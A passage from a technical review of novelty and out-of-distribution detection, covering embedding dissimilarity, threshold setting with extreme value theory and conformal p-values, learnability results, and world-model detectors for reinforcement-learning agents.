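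The other penalty applies to each matrix separately, much like standard weight decay in neural networks. It leaves only rotations free, and rotations do not change cosines, so the cosine similarities are unique. Steck and colleagues say it remains open whether these similarities are the best ones. The penalty that makes them unique was added to improve predictions and has no particular connection to which items people would call alike.

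The researchers tested this on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. The cosines between items varied greatly with the rescaling, even without extreme rescalings. The researchers suggest training directly on cosine similarity, standardising the data beforehand, or converting the vectors back to the original data space before comparing them.

Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers can have different penalties. Cosine similarity can still be useful, as the detection results with nearest neighbours show, but good results with one encoder are poor evidence about another. For text, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular encoder.

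### Measuring along the data

Another approach uses distances in the input space to define distances between feature vectors. It needs a decoder, a network that turns a feature vector back into an input, as generative models have. The length of a curve between two feature vectors is the sum of the small changes in the decoder's output along it, and the length of the shortest such curve is the geodesic distance between the vectors. This is called "pulling back" the input space's metric into the feature space.

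Suppose the decoded data form a half-circle of radius 1. The straight line between its ends has length 2, but the path along the data has length 3.14. Stretching the feature space tenfold doesn't change the path's length, because the decoder has to undo the stretching to produce the same images.

A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the data equally well gives it the same value. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) proves that geodesic distances are identifiable under its assumptions. Two models that generate exactly the same distribution of data must agree on every geodesic distance, however different their feature spaces look. Euclidean distances in the feature space are identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a flat surface, which is a severe restriction on images.

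They then trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. The models used two features for handwritten digits and 64 for photographs of faces. In both cases, geodesic distances varied less from model to model than Euclidean distances. In a separate example with gene activity data, retraining produced similar clusters of cells each time, but the distances between the clusters changed considerably.

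The theorem assumes that the decoder never produces the same output from two different vectors. Some generative models satisfy this by design, but ordinary variational autoencoders, like the one used for the faces, are not guaranteed to. Computing each distance also requires an iterative search for the shortest curve, so comparing a new image with a million stored ones would take a lot of computation. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that found Euclidean distances stable enough to be useful.

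The theorem is also limited for measuring novelty because it covers only points on the surface of images that the decoder can produce. A truly new kind of image probably lies off that surface, so no feature vector decodes to it. Geodesic distance is measured along the surface, so it would leave out the image's distance from the surface, which matters most for novelty.

The other obstacle, which the Lipschitz condition also met, is that someone still has to choose the distance in the input space. Syrota and colleagues accept this and reply that most data come with units of measurement, that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent, and that their method uses the input distance only for very small steps. Small steps help because comparing pixels is more reasonable for two almost identical frames than for two separate photographs. But a flickering lamp can change more pixels than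 a child stepping into the road, and adding up small steps does not correct that.

### The "wrong question" argument

Li and colleagues argue that neither feature-based detectors nor detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty test whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. In their view, the first kind tests whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, and the second tests whether the classifier's choice among known labels is uncertain.

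To measure the effect, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and novel images, which a real detector couldn't do because it has no novel images to train on. They then tested this "oracle" on new images of both kinds and counted its mistakes as irreducible error. With ImageNet as the ordinary images and a difficult collection from other classes as the novel ones, the error was over 5% even for the largest DINOv2 encoder. The word "irreducible" is a little strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

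Most directions in feature space do not help to detect a particular kind of novelty, and they add noise to the distance. For some networks, this second source of error was larger than the first. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the novel images, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others. This may explain why Ren and colleagues found the high-variance directions useful and Janiak and colleagues found the opposite in another network.

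Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of novelty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name, even though the images are ordinary. When the ordinary images were of this kind, uncertainty separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about things absent from their training data. Across 14 networks, detectors based on uncertainty missed more than 60% of the novel images on average.

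#### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues also test possible fixes. Training on examples of unusual images improved detection of new classes in most cases, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. Adding an "anything else" class works when its training examples resemble the novelties that appear later. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, given cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice.

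A more principled fix uses epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little data. This uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited ordinary data, even though novel inputs could still appear. In one experiment, novelty detection did get worse as the training set grew.

Wizgall and colleagues agree that the two questions are different. Good detection does not prove that an uncertainty estimate is correct, and a perfect estimate can still fail to detect novel inputs. But they draw a milder conclusion, that it is fair to judge a score by how well it detects novel inputs if detection is the goal.

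Boult and colleagues' definition supports a further reply, that distance from past examples is the right kind of measure for their framework. The definition counts a state as novel if it is far from everything in the record, whichever distribution it came from. Suppose a training set of street photographs contains no overturned lorry, although the process that produced it would occasionally include one. The first such photograph comes from the same distribution but is still novel under the rule. A photograph of an ordinary street from someone else's collection comes from a different source, but if it is nearly identical to a stored one, the rule counts it as ordinary.

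That reply justifies the form of the score but not the particular distances. If dogs and cats share features, a detector misses the dogs under either definition. The finding about directions is an instance of a gap already in the framework, since choosing which directions matter is part of choosing D.

Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Like a likelihood ratio, this requires some idea of what the other distribution looks like. Their one-dimensional example shows that a correct guess about the novel data improves detection, but a wrong guess can make it much worse than no guess at all. The ordinary data follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and the novel data one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives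 0.92, the best possible, because it in effect treats larger numbers as more novel. If the novel data are instead centred on −2, the perfect model still scores 0.86, but the wrong one falls to 0.08.

### Human judgement as the standard

If neither the network nor the input space supplies the right dissimilarity, human judgments might. People can rate how different two pictures are, which gives a graded standard rather than the "same" or "different" of class labels.

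Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements do not behave like distances. The people he tested preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea, and they rated the similarity higher in that order, which violates symmetry. His example against the triangle inequality was Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common.

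Tversky proposed to compare lists of features instead. If *a* has the features A and *b* has the features B, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

Here *f* measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Let *f* count features, with θ = 1, α = 0.75 and β = 0.25. Suppose a little-known country and a famous one share five features, and people can name two more for the first and six more for the second. The little-known country's similarity to the famous one is 5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 2, while the famous country's similarity to the little-known one is 5 − 4.5 − 0.5 = 0.

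The novelty rule compares a new state with an old one, so order could matter there too. By this formula, a little-known variant would seem less novel to someone who knows the famous original than the original would to someone who knows only the variant. No encoder can reproduce that asymmetry with Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, because both are symmetric. Boult and colleagues' framework permits an asymmetric D, but the designer would have to replace the distance formula as well as the encoder.

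Tversky also found that people's judgments of similarity depend on the other options. When asked which country was most like Austria, people tended to choose Sweden if the alternatives were Hungary and Poland, but Hungary if the alternatives were Sweden and Norway. A single fixed distance between each pair of countries cannot account for both answers.

Encoders can also differ systematically from human judgement. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared people's ratings of word similarity with cosines from the language model BERT. The cosines understated how similar frequent words are, both to other words and to other uses of the same word, even after controlling for words with several meanings. In novelty detection, this error would place the words most common in the model's training data too far from the record.

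One can train an encoder directly on human judgements. Often, people see three pictures and choose which of two is more like the third. Training then adjusts the encoder until the chosen picture is also the closer one in feature space. People find it easier to answer such questions consistently than to rate similarity with a number, but the answers fix only the order of distances, not how large a distance should count as novel. An encoder that puts three pairs at distances of 1, 2 and 3 fits the same answers as one that puts them at 1, 4 and 9. With a threshold of 3.5, none of the pairs are novel under the first encoder, but two are under the second.

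How much of the encoder the training can change also matters. Reweighting the final features can reduce the influence of irrelevant ones, but cannot restore a difference that earlier layers discarded. Human judgement is a suitable standard only for some tasks, such as sorting photographs that people will look at. An agent that balances a pole needs to distinguish situations by how the pole will move, and a person comparing two pictures of the cart could not see that gravity had changed.

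### Agreement between encoders

An engineer without access to the true dissimilarity can still check whether different encoders agree. Each encoder can rank the same new inputs by their smallest distance to the same record. These rankings are comparable across separate networks, although the coordinates and the sizes of the distances are not.

If two encoders produce very different rankings, at least one does not reflect the dissimilarity that matters for the task. If the encoders differ only in their random starting values, the disagreement also shows that some novelty judgments depend on chance.

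Agreement is harder to interpret. When networks trained from different starts agree, their shared ranking is probably not an accident of one training run, but it may come from something else they have in common. For example, two networks that learned only to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks could both rank dogs as ordinary. In Syrota and colleagues' theorem, the models agree on geodesic distances because they fit the same data and use the same distance between inputs. If that input distance is a bad one, the geodesic distances they agree on will be bad too.

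Agreement between encoders is stronger evidence that distances describe the world when the encoders had different training data and objectives, such as one trained on labels and another on images alone, because they are less likely to make the same errors. If all the encoders use images from the same camera, however, comparing more of them cannot recover information the camera did not record.

To test whether a distance describes the world, an evaluator has to compare it with a measure that does not come from an encoder. For the bacteria, that measure was genetic distance, and for handwriting, it was a set of hand-designed measures of style. In a simulator, an evaluator can go further by changing one part of the world in known steps, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the distance between feature vectors grows with each step.

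## How can the threshold be set without examples of novelty?

The novelty rule needs a value for the threshold delta, whatever dissimilarity function the designer chooses. The designer can use ordinary data to estimate how often a given delta causes false alarms, since every alarm on an ordinary input is false. But estimating how many novelties that delta will detect requires the scores of inputs nobody has collected yet.

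For example, suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. With the same ordinary data, this threshold detects 64% of novel inputs if their scores have the same spread and a mean of 2, 13% if the mean is 0.5, and almost none if it is −2.

### Quantiles

The simplest method is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold at the matching quantile of the ordinary examples' scores. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2017) do this in *Multiple Instance Learning with the Optimal Sub-Pattern Assignment Metric* for data in which each example is a set of points, such as the Wi-Fi access points around a phone. They measure the distance from each ordinary example to its nearest neighbour among the others, and suggest the 95th percentile of these distances as the threshold.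 They add that no single threshold is sure to work well in every case.

This lets users choose a false-alarm rate instead of a threshold in units of D. It also adjusts to the encoder's scale, because if every distance becomes ten times larger, so does the quantile, and the same states are judged novel. But a quantile can't correct for a change of units that reverses the order of two states, as switching from metres to centimetres did in the cart example.

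The threshold should be set using examples that did not train the encoder. Scores on training data can be misleading, as they were for the learned features in the handwriting study, and a threshold based on them would probably be too low for new inputs. Designers therefore hold out some ordinary examples as calibration data. They also need to recalculate the quantile as the record grows, because adding examples shrinks nearest-neighbour distances.

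Very low false-alarm rates need a lot of calibration data. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a rate of 5% means 90 false alarms a minute. Limiting false alarms to one a day means a rate of about 1 in 2.6 million frames. Estimating that quantile directly would require several days of video known to contain nothing new.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from less data. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett theorem, is about the largest of many independent values from the same distribution. As the number of values grows, the distribution of their maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, can converge only to a Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull distribution, if it converges at all. The theorem is roughly the equivalent for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages, and it lets a designer model the extremes without knowing the whole distribution.

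In their 2022 paper on CartPole3D, Boult and colleagues use this theory to replace the thresholds that the original framework had merely declared. They record a dissimilarity measure during normal operation, keep its most extreme values and fit a Weibull distribution to them. The fitted probability that an extreme value is no larger than *x* is

$$F(x) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{\xi}} \quad \text{for } x > \mu$$

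where μ is the point at which the distribution starts, σ sets its spread and ξ its shape. Setting F(x) equal to a chosen probability *p* and solving for *x* gives the threshold:

$$\delta_a = \mu + \sigma\,\big(-\ln(1-p)\big)^{1/\xi}$$

The paper describes ξ as negative, but the formula needs the standard positive value. With a negative ξ, F would fall as the dissimilarity grew.

For example, if μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ξ = 2, then for *p* = 0.99, −ln(0.01) is 4.61, its square root is 2.15, and the threshold is 3.07. For *p* = 0.999, the threshold is 3.31. However, *p* refers only to the extreme values used for the fit. If those were the largest 100 of 3,000 recorded values, a *p* of 0.99 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% of 1/30, or about 1 in 3,000.

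The theorem only partly supports the argument for the Weibull. Boult and colleagues argue that the Weibull family must apply because dissimilarities cannot fall below zero. A lower limit justifies a Weibull distribution for the smallest values, but a novelty usually produces large ones, and the largest values follow the reversed Weibull only if they have an upper limit. They acknowledge that some of their measures, such as maximum velocity, have no obvious limit and that another family might suit them better. They use the Weibull for every measure because this is simple and worked well enough.

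### The CartPole3D experiment

CartPole3D puts the cart and pole in a walled arena where balls also move. An episode lasts up to 200 time steps. At each step, the agent pushes the cart in one of four directions or does nothing. It receives 37 to 73 numbers, depending on the number of balls. These give the positions and velocities of the cart, pole and balls, and the positions of the walls.

Boult and colleagues derived 64 dissimilarity variables from these numbers. Thirty-four describe where objects start, nine describe how fast they move, and 21 measure the difference between the state the agent predicted after an action and the state that followed. The researchers ran 3,000 normal trials and recorded the first 40 steps of each, which kept collisions rare. They fitted a separate Weibull distribution for each variable to a tail of 100 extreme values.

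During a test, the agent adds up the 64 Weibull probabilities at each time step. These sums were too noisy to use directly, so it compares their mean and standard deviation over an episode, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, with the normal values, $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$. It does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\log\frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t^2 + (\mu_t-\mu_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

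If the normal mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, an episode with the same values has a divergence of 0, and one with a mean of 0.3 and the same standard deviation has a divergence of 2. The agent accumulates this evidence over episodes. The final decision doesn't come from extreme value theory alone, because the agent also raises the probability of novelty after several failures in a row, by an amount that the researchers call ad hoc.

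A team at another organisation designed the novelties and hid them from the agent's builders. The team tested four types of novelty at three levels of difficulty, with 30 runs of each combination. In each sequence of 200 episodes, the novelty appeared after 20 to 40 normal ones. "Agent" novelties changed the balls, for example their number or size. (The framework uses "agent novelty" in a different sense.) "Action" novelties changed how the balls moved, for example by making them attack the cart.

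For comparison, the builders made a second version that used a Gaussian distribution for each variable instead of a Weibull. It initially raised false alarms in every test, so they made it ignore any value within three standard deviations of the mean. The table gives the results with that correction:

| Type of novelty | Weibull, detected | Weibull, false alarms | Gaussian, detected | Gaussian, false alarms |
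|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| Action | 100% | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Relation | 3% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| Interaction | 1% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

A false alarm here is one raised before the novelty appeared, and a run with a false alarm could not count as a detection. In the first two rows, the Gaussian figures add up to 100%, so all of that version's failures were false alarms. When it detected a novelty correctly, it was faster than the Weibull version, taking 2.7 episodes instead of 3.8 for agent novelties and 4.9 instead of 8.6 for action novelties. Its threshold was probably too low, and a stricter one might have removed much of the difference. Boult and colleagues explain that some variables had much thicker tails than a Gaussian, so ordinary values often went beyond three standard deviations.

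The relation and interaction novelties hardly affected the agent's ability to balance the pole, so missing them did little harm, but the rule counts harmless differences too. The failure arose because the builders had assumed that "interaction" would mean contact between the balls and the cart, so they measured collisions. They later concluded that it probably meant interactions among the balls. Their variables combined all the balls into overall minimum and maximum values, which hide most patterns of that kind. No threshold could have fixed this, because the dissimilarity variables lacked the information. The paper concludes that the method can detect even harmless novelties if designers anticipate the right variables.

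The testers' own judgment of dissimilarity was also a poor guide to how hard a novelty was to detect. They intended the hard novelties to be more similar to the normal world and so harder to detect. But the agent took 15.3 episodes to detect the easy action novelties and only 4.0 for the hard ones, which also disrupted its balancing far more.

All 64 variables came from physical quantities with known meanings, and the agent could predict many of them with a simulator. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fitting a Weibull distribution to each coordinate of an image encoder's feature vector would work as well. Those coordinates have no known meanings, so designers could not choose which ones to combine for "motion" or "interaction".

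### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods make no assumption about the shape of the tail. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to apply them to novelty detection. A designer first trains the encoder and fixes the scoring method, then calculates the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of *n* held-out ordinary inputs. If high scores indicate novelty, the p-value of a new input with score *s* is

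$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where # stands for "the number of". The input counts as novel if *p* is at most the chosen false-alarm rate, α.

The probability that a new ordinary input is declared novel is guaranteed to be at most α. Its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores, so the chance that it is among the top *k* is *k*/(*n* + 1).

The method uses a quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) sets the threshold at the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest calibration score, where *n* is the number of calibration examples and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 5%, that is the 95th score. With 50 examples and α = 1%, it is the 51st, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite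 and nothing counts as novel.

The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent samples from one unchanging source meet this condition. Consecutive video frames usually violate it, and calibration data recorded in summer are not exchangeable with frames recorded in snow.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. A program that gave every input a random score would still have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would detect only 5% of novelties. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the score function determines how well the method finds outliers.

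The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected. With 99 examples and α = 5%, about 44% of calibration sets give an actual false-alarm rate above 5%, and the standard deviation of that rate is 2.2 percentage points. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. For cases such as a company that buys one expensive dataset and has to rely on it, Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Tests that use these p-values sometimes detect fewer novelties.

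### Repeated checks

A false-alarm rate applies to one check, but an agent checks its inputs continually. With a rate of 1% and 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Reducing this chance to 1% requires a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per check. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so reaching that rate takes about 20,000 calibration examples.

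The number of checks grows even faster when an agent monitors many variables. In CartPole3D, monitoring 64 variables over 200 time steps takes 12,800 checks per episode. If the variables were Gaussian, 0.27% of these checks, or about 35 per episode, would find a value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The agent therefore needed a second stage that compares whole episodes.

Successive checks are rarely independent. When one frame causes a false alarm, the next usually will too, so false alarms come in bursts. Conformal p-values are also dependent on each other because they share calibration data. Bates and colleagues show that this can invalidate Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into a single test of whether a batch contains any outlier. When both sets are large and there are three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, the method's intended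 error rate of 5% rises to 20.5%.

#### Controlling the share of false alarms

A designer can instead accept some false alarms and limit their average share of all alarms, which is called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of *m* inputs and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most α*k*/*m*. It then labels the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values as novel. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over calibration sets, even though the p-values are all computed from the same calibration data.

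The procedure can still fail to find anything. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 new inputs and α = 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, so the procedure declares either no inputs novel or at least ten. Even with a perfect detector, which scores every novel input above every ordinary one, it finds an average of only 3.1% of the novel inputs if there are five, but all of them if there are ten.

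Whether an input is judged novel therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch, even if its own score and p-value stay the same. Under Boult and colleagues' rule, it depends only on the record of experience. The procedure also has to wait for a batch, and an agent that must react immediately may not be able to wait.

#### When ordinary conditions change

If the mix of ordinary inputs has changed, for example because more frames are now taken at night, the calibration examples can be reweighted to match. This requires an estimate of how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Hennhöfer and Preisach find that reweighting can also reduce detection, because detection depends on the weight of the few calibration examples with the highest scores.

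Sometimes each variable is ordinary and only the relation between them is new. For example, a temperature of 30 degrees and a snow-covered road are both familiar, but not together. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop conformal p-values for this case in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*. They adjust the p-values using an estimate of how one variable is distributed given the others, and the guarantee still holds for finite amounts of data.

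### When false alarms must be rare

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which averages over all thresholds. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can favour the wrong detector when false alarms are a serious problem. Its dataset contains images from an agent building a pogo stick in Minecraft, and the novel objects are often partly hidden or at the edge of the image.

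They tested five detectors:

- NDCC uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.
- ODIN uses a classifier's confidence after a small change to the image.
- The ensemble uses the average confidence of five classifiers.
- The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the ordinary feature vectors.
- The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each image, and its reconstruction error is the score.

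The table gives each detector's AUROC, its false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to detect 95% of novel images, and the share of novel images it detects when at least 80% of its alarms have to be correct:

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Detected at 80% correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 74.5% | 90.7% | 2.6% |
| ODIN | 70.5% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Autoencoder | 68.9% | 78.0% | 2.7% |
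| One-class support vector machine | 58.4% | 90.3% | 0% |
| Ensemble | 55.4% | 100% | 2.9% |

NDCC has the best AUROC, but the autoencoder has the fewest false alarms at 95% detection. When most alarms have to be correct, the ensemble moves from last place to first, although every detector finds less than 3% of the novel images. The exact order in the last column is uncertain because there were only 890 ordinary test images and the top three detectors each raised one or two false alarms.

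The 80% figure also depends on how common novelty is. Feeney and colleagues weighted the results as if a quarter of all images were novel. If only 1% were, the autoencoder's threshold would still produce false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary images, but only about 11% of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary data is enough to set the false-alarm rate but not the share of alarms that are correct, which also depends on how often novelties occur and how many of them the detector finds.

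A stricter threshold also delays detection. In a separate test on whole episodes, Feeney and colleagues combined the autoencoder with a program that predicted the recorded state of the game. With a threshold that detected 95% of the novel episodes, the combination took 6.9 frames on average to detect the novelty. When they required 95% of alarms to be correct, it detected 75% of the novel episodes and took 12.7 frames.

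Hennhöfer and Preisach found the same problem with AUROC in simulations. Detectors with equal AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found, because only the highest scores matter when false alarms are strictly controlled.

Feeney and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold according to how serious missed novelties and false alarms would be. They include five kinds of novel object in their validation data, arguing that some examples of novelty are often available in practice and that ignoring them would be wasteful. Such examples let a designer estimate a detection rate, but only for similar novelties.

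### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that often no amount of ordinary data is enough to find a good rule. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ordinary data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error achievable with the available rules as the data accumulate. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ordinary and novel distributions in a given family.

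Learning generally fails when ordinary and novel inputs overlap. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and novel ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the best rule is to accept everything if ordinary inputs are more common than novel ones and to reject everything if they are less common. The training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn the best rule in both.

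Removing the overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because they have a limited number of pixels and pixel values. But there are so many possible images that the theorem gives little practical reassurance, since an algorithm could meet its definition of learning even if it worked only after seeing almost every ordinary image.

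The results are better for far novelty, where a minimum gap τ separates ordinary inputs from novel ones. Detection is then learnable by the nearest-neighbour method under some further conditions, including that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Near novelty may overlap with the ordinary inputs, and the paper leaves open when its detection is learnable. It concludes that no single algorithm will work in every situation.

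Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to AUROC and find similar impossibility results. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the difficulty extends beyond choosing delta, and ordinary data may also be insufficient for learning to rank inputs by novelty.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition by also counting detection as learnable when the amount of data needed differs between distributions and has no fixed limit. Even under this definition, detection can be unlearnable when normal and novel inputs don't overlap. In one example, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. If every novel input is the number that the correct rule excludes, no finite sample of the other numbers is enough to identify it. This disproves a conjecture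 by Fang and colleagues that such simple sets of rules would be learnable whenever one of the rules is perfect.

Other assumptions make detection learnable under the relaxed definition. A distance-based method works if ordinary and novel inputs don't overlap and the density of novel inputs changes smoothly. A density-based method works if the density of ordinary inputs changes smoothly. Both methods need a known limit on how sharply the density can change.

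When the gap τ is known, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. This is Boult and colleagues' rule with delta equal to τ. The algorithm never misses a novelty, however few training examples it has, and its false alarms become rarer as it gets more. If the ordinary inputs also lie in a region of known maximum width, the amount of data needed has a limit that can be calculated in advance. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, covering it takes on the order of 100 examples in two dimensions but $10^{100}$ in 100 dimensions.

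The guarantee applies to feature vectors only if the encoder preserves the gap, which feature collapse can close. τ also depends on the novel inputs, so it cannot be determined from ordinary data. A designer who knows τ for some kind of novelty can compare it with the threshold set from calibration data for an acceptable false-alarm rate. If the calibrated threshold is below τ, the detector meets the false-alarm target and catches every novelty of that kind. If it is above τ, the detector may miss some of those novelties until more experience or a better encoder lowers the threshold.

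## How is dissimilarity computed for an agent that acts over time?

If gravity doubles while a program is landing a simulated spacecraft, the lander may still pass only through positions and speeds that it has passed through many times before. The stronger gravity changes how one state leads to the next, and a detector that compares single observations with a record of earlier ones can miss that change.

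In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation that describes the craft with eight numbers. They fitted the detectors to 30 ordinary flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault. When the fault shifted the observations themselves, a density estimate separated faulty from normal steps almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. In another test, they replaced each observation with one from a few steps earlier. Density detectors could not detect the delay because a late observation still looks ordinary, and the best of the eight detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.697.

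The hardest change to detect in the lander's dynamics enlarged its movements only on steps when it fired its main engine. The best detector for this fault, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action, had an AUROC of only 0.636. It also had the highest average AUROC over all nine faults, 0.874, compared with 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance.

### Predicting what follows an action

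A network that predicts what will follow an action is called a world model. In many designs, an encoder *h* turns each observation into a latent state, the model's internal summary of the situation, and another network *g* predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The simplest novelty score is the mismatch between the prediction and what the agent then observes:

$$\lVert h(x_{t+1}) - g(h(x_t), a_t) \rVert$$

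This is a learned version of the CartPole measure, which applies the same push in two worlds and compares the results. Here, the world model predicts the result in the old world, and the real world provides the other result. The prediction starts from the agent's latest observation, so nobody has to know the strength of gravity or arrange a second street to match the first.

However, any error in the model counts as a difference between the worlds. The score covers one action from one state, whereas the CartPole measure averages over many. The size of the score also depends on the scale of the encoder's features. Past experience affects the score only through training, as with a density model.

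Researchers can use a simulator to check whether such a score responds to the size of a change. Mittag and colleagues multiplied the lander's changes of state by factors from 1.15 to 2.2. The AUROC of the prediction-based detector rose with each increase in the factor, from 0.608 to 0.927.

### Danesh and Fern's recurrent network

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built an early benchmark for this problem from seven simulated control tasks, including CartPole. They compared sensor faults with changes to the dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity. They avoided changes that made the agent fail immediately, because those are trivial to detect.

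Their main detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), has a memory of earlier observations and samples several possible next observations. Five separately trained models each draw eight samples, and the score is the average distance from these 40 samples to the actual observation. Because the network does not receive the agent's actions, it learns the world and the agent's behavior together, so a change in behavior could raise the score even if the world stays the same.

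Danesh and Fern turned scores into alarms with the cumulative sum method, which adds up the excess over a normal level and never lets the total fall below zero. For example, suppose errors normally average 1, the method tolerates an extra 0.5, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 3. A lasting rise to 2.5 adds 1 per step and triggers the alarm on the fourth step. A single error of 2.5 also adds 1, but the next two ordinary steps remove it.

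Averaged over four prediction methods, the AUROC in the seven tasks was 92% to 96% for sensor faults but only 77% to 83% for changed dynamics. RIQN also raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use.

### A bound in place of a threshold

The cumulative sum method needs a threshold and a tolerance, which Danesh and Fern set by hand. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) object in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that tuning such values requires some idea of how large the novelties will be, although novelties are supposed to be unforeseeable. They instead compare several predictions from the same model.

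They use DreamerV2, a world model that keeps a running memory of past images and actions. Its latent state contains 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and the model gives a probability to each value. The detector calculates these probabilities with and without the current image, and with and without the memory:

| Symbol | Information the model uses |
|---|---|
| $p_{mx}$ | Memory and current image |
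| $p_m$ | Memory only |
| $p_x$ | Current image only |
| $p_0$ | Neither |

It compares them using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the CartPole3D agent also used. The image counts as ordinary if

$$KL(p_{mx}\,\Vert\,p_m) \le KL(p_{mx}\,\Vert\,p_0) - KL(p_{mx}\,\Vert\,p_x)$$

The left side measures how far the image moves the model from its earlier prediction. The right side simplifies to the average of $\log(p_x/p_0)$, weighted by $p_{mx}$. Both sides therefore measure how much the image adds, the left for a model with its memory and the right for a model without it. In a familiar world, the model can already predict most of what the image will show from memory, so the left side should be smaller.

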